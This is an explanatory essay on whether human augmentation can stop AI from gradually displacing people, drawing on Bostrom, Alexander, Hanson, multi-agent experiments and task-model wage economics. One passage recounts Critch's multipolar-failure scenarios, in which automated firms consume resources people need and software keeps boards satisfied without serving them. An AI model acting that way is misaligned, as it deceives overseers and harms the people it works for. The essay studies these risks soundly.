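# Whether human augmentation can prevent the gradual replacement of people by AI

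## The argument and the terms it uses

Gradual replacement is a scenario in which people lose their place in the economy, and eventually everywhere else, without any sudden takeover or catastrophe. Machines become better or cheaper than people at one task after another, and whoever needs those tasks done switches to machines. In the bleakest version, the process ends in a productive civilisation with no conscious beings in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagined minds that hand over their abilities piece by piece, and the blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive in turn. Neither predicted that this would happen. A common reply is that people can keep up through human augmentation, which covers AI assistants, implants, drugs, genetic changes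 and, in the most extreme case, running a person's brain on a computer.

Accountancy illustrates what "one thing after another" means. *How do they match*, a page in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists tasks that accountants do. They include computing the taxes a client owes, analysing budgets, verifying financial statements, recommending changes to management, advising clients on long-range tax or estate plans, and checking whether a system still under development will work as planned. Some of this work is arithmetic, some is drafting, and some is deciding what to tell a client who wants a different answer.

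Suppose the accountant's firm buys software that computes the tax. The accountant keeps the job and is probably glad of the help. A few years later, a program drafts the budget reports and the accountant corrects them. Then a program spots suspicious entries more reliably than the accountant does, and the firm stops paying for a human check. Advice is the last task the accountant keeps, perhaps because clients like dealing with a person, but then a rival firm starts selling machine advice at a tenth of the price. By then no part of the work needs an accountant, though nobody decided to abolish the job.

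### The terms

A function is one separable thing a person does in a role or in their mind, such as calculating, drafting, remembering or deciding. Economists who study work usually call this a "task". A role, such as accountant, judge or grandmother, is a position in an economy, an institution or a relationship, and it consists of many functions.

Automation happens when a machine performs a function that a person used to perform, such as calculating a tax bill. Augmentation happens when a tool, an implant or a biological change makes a person better at a function that the person still performs. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives the example of a stethoscope, which improves a doctor's diagnosis but still leaves the doctor to make it. Outsourcing means handing a mental function to an outside system and keeping only the result. An accountant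 who asks a program whether a client should sell a house, and passes on the answer without following the reasoning, has outsourced that judgment, even though the accountant's job title and fee stay the same.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads from or writes to the nervous system and connects it to a computer. One example is an implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor by trying to move a hand. An upload is a hypothetical emulation of a particular person's brain on a computer. Bostrom describes how one might be made by freezing the brain, slicing it and scanning the slices. Software would then reconstruct a map of the neurons and the strengths of their connections, which a large enough computer could run. If the procedure worked, the upload would have the person's memories.

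A system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. An accountant can get bored adding up a long ledger, but hardly anyone supposes that a spreadsheet feels anything when it adds up the same ledger.

### The six premises

Laid out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Roles and minds divide into functions, which machines can take over separately.
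2. For each function, a machine eventually becomes better than a person, or cheaper.
3. People, firms and states that keep the human version of a function lose ground to competitors that adopt the machine.
4. Human work has no lasting refuge. New kinds of work, and work that customers want from a human being in particular, do not keep a place open for most people.
5. The systems that replace people are not conscious.
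6. Nobody coordinates to stop the process or to redirect it.

The conclusion is that people lose their roles one function at a time until only systems without consciousness remain.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways one kind of agent can outcompete another. It can take the other's resources until the other dies out. In the milder case, the losers survive, perhaps without shrinking in number, but hold an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom doubts that the losers could protect their property forever, and regards even the milder outcome as a disaster because of everything the lost resources could have supported. The six premises by themselves establish only the milder outcome. The conclusion that people will die out requires a further premise, that people who earn nothing eventually lose what they own.

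A list of tasks also makes Premise 1 look more obvious than it is. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) presents an economic model of occupations which assumes that tasks come in bundles, so each worker has to perform all the tasks in the occupation that machines have not taken over. Its example is filing receipts for travel expenses, which takes no special training, but which a professional can't easily delegate because only the traveller knows why the expense arose. Where functions are bundled like this, a machine has to perform all of them before it can replace anyone. Replacement could still happen, but it would come later and more abruptly than the accountant's story suggests.

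Each premise could be false while the other five are true, and what happens to people depends on which one fails. If premise 5 is false and the machines are conscious, people still lose their roles, because an employer comparing prices doesn't need to know whether the cheaper worker feels anything. But the resulting world would still contain experience, and whether it is a good world would depend on what its inhabitants' lives are like. Bostrom allows for a case in which conscious workers survive and do nothing but drudgery. Tractors are an example of premise 5 holding while premise 4 fails. They are not conscious and they replaced a great many farm workers, but the descendants of those workers found other things to do.

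The historical record supports the optimists on premise 4. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, report that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in occupational specialities that did not exist in 1940. They do not treat this record as a guarantee, and they work through a scenario in which human labour loses all its scarcity value. They also explain that earlier machines followed rules that somebody had to write down, whereas current AI systems learn from examples, including skills that people have but cannot explain. This is a reason for caution, because a machine that learns from examples might pick up a new occupation about as fast as people do.

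If premise 3 fails, people carry on even if they are slow and expensive, as home bakers do alongside bread factories. If premise 6 fails, governments could tax or restrict the replacement of people even if all the other premises hold.

### The augmentation reply

Supporters of augmentation say that humans can improve along with machines. An accountant with an AI assistant brings both human and machine strengths to the job. In more ambitious versions, an implant, a genetic change or an upload would raise the person's own capacities, and some technologists propose that people merge with AI outright. If this works, premise 2 matters much less, because the machine competes with an augmented person. Premise 3 would then fail, because a firm gives up nothing by keeping a person in the function. Premise 4 would also fail if augmented people can move into new work as it appears. This reply does not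 affect premise 1, and its supporters need not take a view on whether machines are conscious (premise 5) or whether governments will act (premise 6).

Acemoglu and colleagues offer an economic reason to take the reply seriously. They argue that a tool has to be nearly flawless to work unsupervised, but can be far from flawless and still be useful as an adviser to an expert. They therefore expect AI to be better at collaborating than at automating in many more cases than not. This is a judgment about how reliable AI was in early 2026, whereas premise 2 is about what happens "eventually", and each gain in reliability slightly weakens the argument for keeping the expert.

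The word "augmented" is also hard to apply. The same tax software automates the accountant's calculations and augments the accountant's advising by freeing time and removing errors. It is therefore unclear whether an accountant who uses it is keeping up with the machines or is at stage one of being replaced.

### Automation or augmentation?

In its March report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) classifies conversations as directive, feedback loop, task iteration, validation or learning. It counts the first two types as automation and the other three as augmentation. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared how people produce the same thing in different products. In its chat and office products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which is built for longer independent work by the model, the median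 session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. The requests were similar, but people kept more of the choosing and rewording in the chat and office products.

Even this comparison covers only what happens inside the session. HR Dive, a trade publication, quotes a caveat from Anthropic that a user might ask for a complete memo, which looks like automation, and then edit it alone, which would make it augmentation. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the conversation log because it doesn't include the later editing.

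The answer also depends on who uses the tool. A coding assistant writes routine code, which gives a senior engineer more time for design but replaces the main work a junior engineer is paid to do. Autor and Thompson therefore expect the same assistant to raise senior pay and lower entry-level pay. That is a forecast, but they have data from 1980 to 2018 on a similar case. Computers took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them the harder reconciliations, and over that period the clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks no longer had to do tracking and price calculations and were left with counting and stocking shelves. Their wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%. It would be odd to call either result simply augmentation, since employment fell in one occupation and wages fell in the other.

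Some economists think the design of an AI tool largely determines whether it replaces workers or augments them. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three tools with the same goal, the safe maintenance of aircraft or spacecraft. The "Automator" directs an untrained worker through a headset, so the airline no longer needs to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. The "Assistant" suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then handle rarer faults. "Liftoff" trains mechanics to service spacecraft, a job that hardly anyone does yet. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) makes a similar point about a real system, CheXpert, which reads X-rays. When its assessment differed from the radiologist's, the radiologist could accept or overrule it but not discuss it with the system. A different design could have allowed the two to work towards a third diagnosis.

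Acemoglu and colleagues also break "augmentation" into narrower categories. An electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster at an existing task, which they call labour-augmenting. It may or may not raise the electrician's pay, since faster work can also push prices down. A robot that installs the cable is automation. A technology that lets less expert workers do what only experts did before is "expertise-leveling", which is good for the newcomers and often bad for the experts. Fibre-optic networks created new kinds of wiring work. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only this creation of new tasks unambiguously good for workers. They add that most real technologies mix several categories.

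Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, go further and call the dichotomy misleading, because the same technology can automate one person's work and augment another's. London taxi drivers used to spend three to four years memorising the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill and taxi drivers' wages fell, but they also let almost anyone with a car do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber.

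Their formal model has the same structure. Making a product takes two tasks, and output is the smaller of the two amounts, Y = min(y₁, y₂), so neither task is any use without the other. Only specialists are good at task 1, while anyone can do task 2. At the start, firms hire only specialists, who do both. Then an AI takes over task 1, and workers without the special skill can enter the trade. If the AI is cheap enough and little is lost by splitting up the job, workers' total income rises. This result depends on there being many people who couldn't enter the trade before because they lacked the skill. If all workers are specialists, wages can fall instead.

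It also depends on people continuing to do task 2, which is an assumption of the model that premises 2 and 4 contradict. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, raises this objection to the whole distinction, which he calls "conceptually vague". He notes that one can say the knitting frame augmented its operator only by overlooking the several other workers it displaced, and that nobody can be sure the skills a machine augments today will not soon be obsolete.

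Much of the confusion goes away if "automate" and "augment" describe what happens to a particular task, rather than a type of tool. The map automated navigating and augmented driving. How long that helps the driver depends on how long people still do the driving, and Acemoglu and colleagues already list driving among the work that AI seems likely to automate.

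## Minds outsourced module by module, and an economy without people

In Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", people hand over parts of their own minds, whereas the accountant loses tasks to external software.

Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate one module of an uploaded mind, such as the part that handles arithmetic, and connect it to modules from other minds. The modules may need training before they can exchange signals. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they can work with more partners, which pushes everyone towards the standard. Several standards might coexist, with some modules specialising in translating between them.

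By then there is a market in mental functions. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can buy time from a firm Bostrom calls Arithmetic-Modules Inc. It can hire a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it hires an "executive module", which scans its goals and manages its assets and personal life to match. Bostrom compares uploads that prefer to do these things themselves to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. They enjoy it, but they are less efficient than the others and lose out over time. He thinks the result could be a rich and very complex society with no conscious being in it. Whether the outsourcing would happen and whether consciousness would vanish as a result are separate questions.

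The uploads that outsource their functions are already augmented about as far as anyone has proposed. They don't age, they can copy themselves, and they can gain an ability by connecting a module. This doesn't protect them from replacement, because the technology that lets an upload add a better arithmetic module also lets it remove its own. Anyone who recommends uploading as a way to keep up with machines therefore needs a further reason to expect uploads to keep their own functions.

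### Why the hobbyists lose

Hobbyists do well enough today, which Bostrom attributes to the slack people currently live with. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs, but hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support, so the economy has grown faster than the population and average income has risen. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would need no childhood, so their population might double within days, faster than any economy could grow. If nobody limited copying, average income would fall until an upload could barely afford to exist. An upload that used 5% more computing time than its rivals for the same work would then be unable to pay its bills.

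With limits on copying, the hobbyists are more likely to be outcompeted in the milder sense, surviving with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose hobbyists and outsourcers start with equal wealth, which grows by 9% a year for the hobbyists and 10% for the outsourcers. After a century the hobbyists are about 5,500 times richer than they were, but their share has fallen from 50% to 29%. After five centuries it is about 1%. Whether they would mind depends partly on whether they can keep what they own. Bostrom points out that the outsourcers could get governments to pass laws in their favour instead of robbing anyone openly. They would also reach unclaimed resources in space first.

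Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares the outsourcers to viral RNA in a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying it, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated this many times. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything else except replicate, and the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. Sotala expects minds to lose their human features in the same way once technology removes the constraints that made those features useful.

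The comparison with Spiegelman's RNA fits a single upload better than it fits an economy. Spiegelman supplied everything the RNA needed, whereas in Bostrom's market somebody still has to do the arithmetic that uploads outsource. An upload can drop any function it can buy from others, but the economy has to keep every useful function somewhere.

In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but lose nearly everything except work. People like jokes, games, art, friendship and parenting because those tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom sees no guarantee that these tastes will remain advantageous. The winners might be minds that work without pause on dull tasks, such as improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he returned to the world without consciousness and described it as a Disneyland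 without children, full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

### The battery company

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* describes a similar outcome without any uploading. A company makes batteries for electric cars, and at the start everyone involved has a purpose. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother wants a car to drive her child to soccer. Then a design algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a program replaces the chief executive. Each change is good for profits. Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm becomes the owner. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If every company does this, the economy can go on building mines, roads and factories indefinitely, with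 nobody at the end of the chain who wants anything.

The last two replacements are harder to explain than the first three, because nobody can fire a company's customers the way a board can fire its chief executive. Alexander sees this difficulty and argues against himself. The first companies had only people to sell to, later companies sold to those companies, and so on, so every chain of demand should end with a person. Similarly, people put up the original money, so they should be the shareholders of last resort however many funds own other funds, although Alexander isn't certain of this.

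He can imagine exceptions. One firm might make mining robots from steel while another used those robots to produce steel, and the two could trade forever. But nobody has a reason to pay for such a loop, so it would have to arise by accident. A philanthropist might also set up an automated charity that funds mathematical research. If it held 0.1% of the money, it would direct about 0.1% of the economy, with people directing the rest.

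Alexander worries more about small deviations that add up. There might be a hundred layers of firms between a mining company and the nearest human customer, each slightly out of line with what the next one wants. If each layer preserved 99% of the purpose passed to it and the losses compounded, about 37% would survive a hundred layers. At 95% per layer, less than 1% would. Real markets correct some of this, because suppliers lose orders when their products suit buyers less well. The correction is weaker where firms make money without improving anything people use. Alexander's example is a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the time signals take to cross the Atlantic, which would serve no human need he can identify.

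So an economy without people would require both a series of profitable replacements and something going wrong. Alexander doubts this will happen, because he expects a superintelligent AI to emerge from a laboratory before anyone has built an economy around such systems. He also thinks the automated economy could be very good for people at first, especially if governments gave every citizen shares in it.

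The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), who credits Alexander with the idea, tells several versions of it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one, software replaces managers first and engineers later, and in another the order is reversed. In a third, banks automate to keep up with their customers. All three end with companies that trade mainly with each other and use up resources that people need to live, because at each stage the firms that automate least lose out to their competitors.

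If Critch is right, augmenting one profession may change only the order of events. A firm with a brilliant AI-assisted engineer can still automate its management. But these are stories, and they assume that the software running a company doesn't faithfully do what the shareholders want. If it did, it would not leave them without air or farmland. Critch's companies reach that point because their boards can no longer tell whether the software is serving people or merely keeping them satisfied.

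### Alexander and Hanson on the human design

*The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a society of uploads, which Hanson calls "ems". As Alexander explains in *Book Review: Age of Em*, an employer who needs a thousand programmers could copy the best one a thousand times. Wages would then fall to the cost of the hardware an em runs on.

Alexander expects employers to then edit the copies. Hanson had suggested that ems might accept a change that suppressed sexual desire. Alexander imagines two more edits: a permanent, precisely targeted stimulant that keeps the worker's mind from drifting off the task, and a switch that lets the boss control the worker's feelings of reward. After enough of these edits, he thinks there would be almost no interesting difference between an em and a machine.

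Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrates how useful human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and motivation explains little of the effect. A wandering mind neglects the current task but notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate work often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help to form and maintain. These traits spread because they once helped people compete. Hanson therefore expects competitive pressure to "repair, reform, and repurpose" the parts of the human mind, whereas Alexander expects it to discard them.

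According to a passage that Alexander quotes from the book, mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. A worker therefore needs one minute of rest for every ten minutes of work to keep performance from declining overall.

But the book also describes a way around this, in which a surgeon em sleeps for one night and the hospital saves a copy of the rested mind. When the em gets tired, the hospital deletes it after the current operation and starts another from the saved copy. The hospital has a rested surgeon every day, though the em slept only once. An employer could do the same with holidays by giving one em a day off, making a thousand copies that remember it, and deleting them after their shift. Rest still makes ems more productive, but they spend very few of their hours resting. The benefits of mind-wandering and friendship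 are harder to store, because they depend on the current problem and colleagues.

A reader argues in a comment under Hanson's post that if somebody modifies one em to do the same work with 10% less processing power, copies of that em can take over an entire industry, which would lead many researchers to look for such modifications. Repairing and repurposing could then remove much of the original design through a long series of small improvements. Hanson's conclusion allows for this, since he limits it to the early em era and offers no long-term assurances. According to Alexander's review, Hanson expects the whole era to last a year or two by the calendar, although ems running at high speed would experience it as thousands of years.

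Hanson's reply also depends on starting with an em, a complete human mind that nobody fully understands, so altering it is easier than building a replacement. AI developers have no such starting point to preserve. Alexander notes in the review that engineers built cars without copying muscle, aeroplanes without flapping wings, and power stations without imitating the chemistry of a cell. Hanson assumed in his book that ems would come first and that human-level AI was probably centuries away, but capable AI systems arrived while human uploads were still hypothetical.

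Part of the reply still applies to AI. Any good worker has to think beyond the immediate task now and then, and firms that deal with each other need some basis for trust. Developers therefore have reason to give AI systems those abilities. They don't have the same reason to reproduce the daydreams, affection or need for sleep through which people happen to have acquired them. The reply gives some grounds for expecting uploads to stay human for a while, but few for expecting AI systems to become human or employers to keep people on.

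### Whether minds come apart into modules

Both scenarios rely on premise 1, that machines can take over functions separately. Bostrom concedes that this may be wrong for minds. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both might have to fit the executive module. Standardisation would then fail, and the most efficient unit might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind. But he sees no reason to be confident of this. Human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which nobody can copy at will or join with fast connections.

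In a footnote, Bostrom refers readers to the economics of why firms exist, which deals with the similar problem of whether a firm should make a component or buy it. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) summarises the standard answer, which is that firms do better to make things that need close coordination with their central decisions, or that are hard to specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. Applied to a mind, this suggests that people would outsource arithmetic early, because anyone can state the problem and check the answer, and would outsource deciding what to do with their lives late, if at all.

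Hanson was discussing a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to consist of many narrow services supplied by different firms. Critics replied that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that a system trained on a whole task tends to outperform one assembled from parts. Hanson thought the critics were too quick to dismiss the history of business and software, where large unstructured systems have repeatedly disappointed people.

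Since then, the general-purpose model has become the usual starting point. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, uses invented prices to illustrate how this changes the timing of automation. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, firms will automate the most profitable tasks first and the others much later. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, firms will automate almost nothing until the model exists, and then they can afford to automate almost everything at once. Barnett still expects specialisation afterwards, because small models are cheaper to run. A chief executive's job probably requires a broad program, unlike translation, which a narrow one can do.

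A market in machine skills like Bostrom's is also taking shape. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of AI agents (programs that plan and act in several steps) could write a financial report that none of them could write alone. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trend, and a coordinator assembles the result. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find and use each other's skills, much as Bostrom's modules do. Tomašev and colleagues think general intelligence might first appear in such a network as a whole, without any single member having it. People could also belong to the network, but the agents might set the goals and hire human experts only for narrow tasks or physical work.

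In experiments, dividing work among AI agents helped on some tasks and did serious harm on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent keeps the whole history of its work in view, while team members have to compress it into messages. Teams also amplified errors, 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the results.

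*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) explains the loss in communication with the data processing inequality. Suppose one agent reads a document X and writes a summary Y, and another agent produces an answer Z from the summary alone. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, so the second agent can't recover what the summary left out. In the paper's experiments, single agents matched or beat teams with the same reasoning budget on questions that require several linked facts.

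In *PACE* (2026), agents that debated each other led single agents by 0.077 at the smallest budget, 100 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), but that budget cut off the reasoning of both. At 1,000 tokens and above, the single agents led by 0.023 to 0.035. Giving a team more computing than a single agent doesn't necessarily put it ahead. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of a planner, an executor and a critic used two to three times as much computing as a single agent on simulated household tasks, but the team and the single agent each succeeded 73.9% of the time.

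Long tasks may be better divided among several agents than given to one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a proof that a team's relative advantage grows without bound as a task gets deeper. The paper compares what is lost at each handover with how a single agent's performance changes during a long task. For a ledger-reconciliation task, it uses these two measurements to predict the length beyond which a chain of agents, each doing five steps, should beat a single agent.

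These experiments test Bostrom's idea only indirectly, because each team member is a language model with many abilities rather than a separate module for arithmetic or language. Kim and colleagues also count an agent that uses outside tools as a single agent, so their results are no argument against handing arithmetic to a calculator. The results suggest that a function with a clear input and output is easy to detach, while a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the earlier ones is hard to divide. The accountant's tax calculation is easy to detach, but advice to a client whose affairs the accountant has followed for twenty years probably isn't.

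Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that every function can be outsourced separately. But this protects people less than it seems to, because the efficient bundle of functions doesn't have to be a person. A general model already combines language, arithmetic and planning, and a firm can replace an employee with the whole bundle at once.

Tightly connected minds would also be harder to augment, because people couldn't simply buy a better language module and plug it in if it had to fit the mind using it. Modules that fit any mind would make augmentation easy, but they would also make the outsourcing that Bostrom describes easy. Augmentation would work best if minds were open enough to accept new parts but integrated enough that the old ones remained worth keeping. Nobody has shown that human minds are like this, or that they would stay like this as the parts on sale improved.

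## What happens to wages when tasks are automated one after another

Economists usually study how automation affects wages with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in papers published from 2018 onwards. In this model, an economy's output comes from many tasks, and either labour or capital can perform each of them. Capital here includes machines, software and computing power. When machines take over a task, the people who did it lose that work, which economists call the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper, so the economy grows and needs more of the tasks that people still do, which is called the productivity effect. New tasks may also appear that people do better than machines. Wages can rise or fall, depending on which of these forces is strongest.

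### The tenth task

Suppose an accountant charges $500 for a tax file that involves ten tasks of an hour each, and so earns $50 an hour. Software then takes over nine of the tasks at $2 each. A file now takes the accountant one hour instead of ten, and the software costs $18 a file. If competition brings the price down to $118, the accountant earns $100 an hour and clients pay less than a quarter of what they did. If the price falls to $58, the accountant earns $40 an hour, which is less than before.

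The price depends on how many more files clients want. Ten accountants can now do the work of a hundred, so all ten stay busy only if clients order ten times as many files. If clients order four times as many, the trade needs only four of the ten. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, writes that the time saved may go into more valuable work, lower costs may bring out demand that nobody had served, or employers may keep the savings.

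Then a machine learns to do the tenth task for $5. A complete file now costs $23 in machine time, and no client has a reason to pay a person more than $5 for the last hour of work. The accountant's pay for that hour falls from $100 to $5, even though the accountant is as skilled and as fast as the week before.

Until then the tenth task was a bottleneck task, one that limits total output however much the other tasks improve. Pay was high because only people could do it. Augmentation is worth most while a task is a bottleneck, because an accountant who becomes twice as fast at it finishes twice as many files and earns up to $200 an hour. Once a machine can do an hour of the accountant's work for $5, doubling the accountant's speed raises pay from $5 to $10 an hour. The accountant would have to become twenty times as fast to earn $100 again, and double that speed each time the machine's price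 halved.

For the same reason, augmentation and replacement can look alike until late in the process. Anyone who studied these accountants after the third, sixth or ninth task was automated would have found them getting more done with the help of software, and perhaps earning more. But nobody could have told from their output or pay how close a machine was to learning the tenth task.

### The model in symbols

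Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, follow the task model to the point where machines can do every task that people can, which is how they define artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computing a machine needs to perform the task. Output is

Y = A [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and A is the general level of productivity. A task's complexity is i, y(i) is how much of that task the economy performs, and Φ(i) is the share of tasks with complexity i or less. The integral adds up the tasks' contributions. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, so tasks are poor substitutes. As σ approaches zero, output depends entirely on whichever task is scarcest, as in the two-task model of Agrawal,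 Gans and Goldfarb.

A second equation determines who can do what:

y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) if i < I, and y(i) = ℓ(i) if i ≥ I

Here k(i) is the capital and ℓ(i) the labour that firms assign to task i, and I is the frontier of automation. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below the frontier. Technical progress moves the frontier upwards.

The table below applies these equations to an economy with one worker and ten units of capital, each of which can do as much of an automatable task as the worker. Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With A = 1 and σ = 0.5, output Y is 1/(Φ²/10 + (1−Φ)²) and the wage is (1−Φ)²Y². These formulas hold until Φ reaches 10/11, after which output and the wage stay constant.

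| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage more than quadruples by the time machines can do 70% of the tasks, and then loses all of that gain. At 91%, the tasks that only people can do no longer fill the worker's day. The worker spends the remaining time on tasks that machines also do, and earns what a unit of capital earns. Wages can therefore collapse while 9% of tasks still require a person. The reversal is more sudden in Korinek and Suh's example with σ = 0.2, where wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%.

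In the table, labour's share of income falls from the start, even while the wage is rising. A falling labour share in national statistics is therefore weak evidence that workers are losing out, though it matters more when wages fall too. The share alone also doesn't show how much of the fall comes from AI rather than from trade, bargaining power or older technology.

### How fast machines advance

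The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In practice, firms respond to automation by buying more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks scarcer and better paid. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

In the "business as usual" scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and the tasks never run out. Output and wages grow by about 2% a year. In the "baseline AGI" scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before then, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years instead, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, AI rapidly takes over a large group of tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse early and start to recover around year nine, when investment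 has caught up and human labour is scarce again.

With the model's parameter values, and if human tasks never run out, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and if the rate exceeds 18% a year, wages eventually collapse. These values are illustrative, but they show how automation can benefit workers for decades and then harm them as it continues.

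Wages depend more on whether human tasks ever run out than on any of these rates. Korinek and Suh argue that they might, because the brain has finite computing capacity. If they do run out, wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest. Even an endless supply of human tasks may not keep wages up if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource to the "business as usual" scenario and give it 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and lose their premium over capital after 25. Automated research, by contrast, can raise wages even after machines have learned every task, because it raises A.

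In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, each worker has a skill level J, the most complex task that worker can do. Once the frontier of automation passes J, the worker earns only what capital earns. An implant or a drug that raises J would keep the worker ahead of the frontier for longer. But Korinek and Suh assume that the frontier moves exponentially, and they note that the computing power behind leading AI systems had been doubling roughly every six months. If the frontier keeps that pace, an augmentation that lets someone handle tasks 16 times as complex gains them four doublings, or two years. At the slower pace of Moore's law, with a doubling about every two years, it gains them eight years. A single augmentation therefore only delays the fall in wages, and to prevent it people would need improvements that arrive as fast as those in AI.

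### A ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where wages settle once computers can do all work in principle and computing power keeps growing. The amount of work of type ω that gets done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L(ω) is human labour, Q(ω) is the computing power assigned to that work, and α(ω) is the computing power needed to reproduce one unit of human work. Physical work fits the same equation if Q also includes energy and computers control the machinery.

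Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if its amount or value must grow without limit for output to do so. Growing food, producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality, literature and judging court cases. Restrepo proves that computers eventually take over at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, although some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

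People can still earn money after that, because their work saves the computing needed to do the same work. The wage for a skill approaches the value of the computing needed to reproduce the most demanding work that people with the skill can do. A surgeon can earn $300 an hour if reproducing an hour of surgery takes $300 of computing, but only $3 if it takes $3. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than the computing to replace them would cost, since otherwise firms would automate it.

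The ceiling on wages could be high at first. Restrepo puts the capacity of all existing computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of one brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so the world's computers could simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. But most work probably requires far less computing than simulating a brain. Korinek and Suh observe that a computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain may use the equivalent of billions. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing capacity may one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second. Eight billion brains would then supply roughly one part in 10²⁶ of the total, and labour's share of income would be close to zero even if wages were comfortable.

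Restrepo also concludes, more optimistically, that total wages end up higher than in the economy before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so their work can't be worth less outside it. But the comparison is with an economy in which computers do no work. It doesn't rule out a fall from the high wages people may earn just before the last tasks are automated, and Restrepo finds such a fall when automation has to wait for better algorithms rather than for more computers. The result also covers only the sum of wages, so some people can lose while others gain. Finally, the zone needs land and energy, which AGI firms may also want. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand their supply, and that the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would rise in any case. However, people who own no land may not share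 in that rise.

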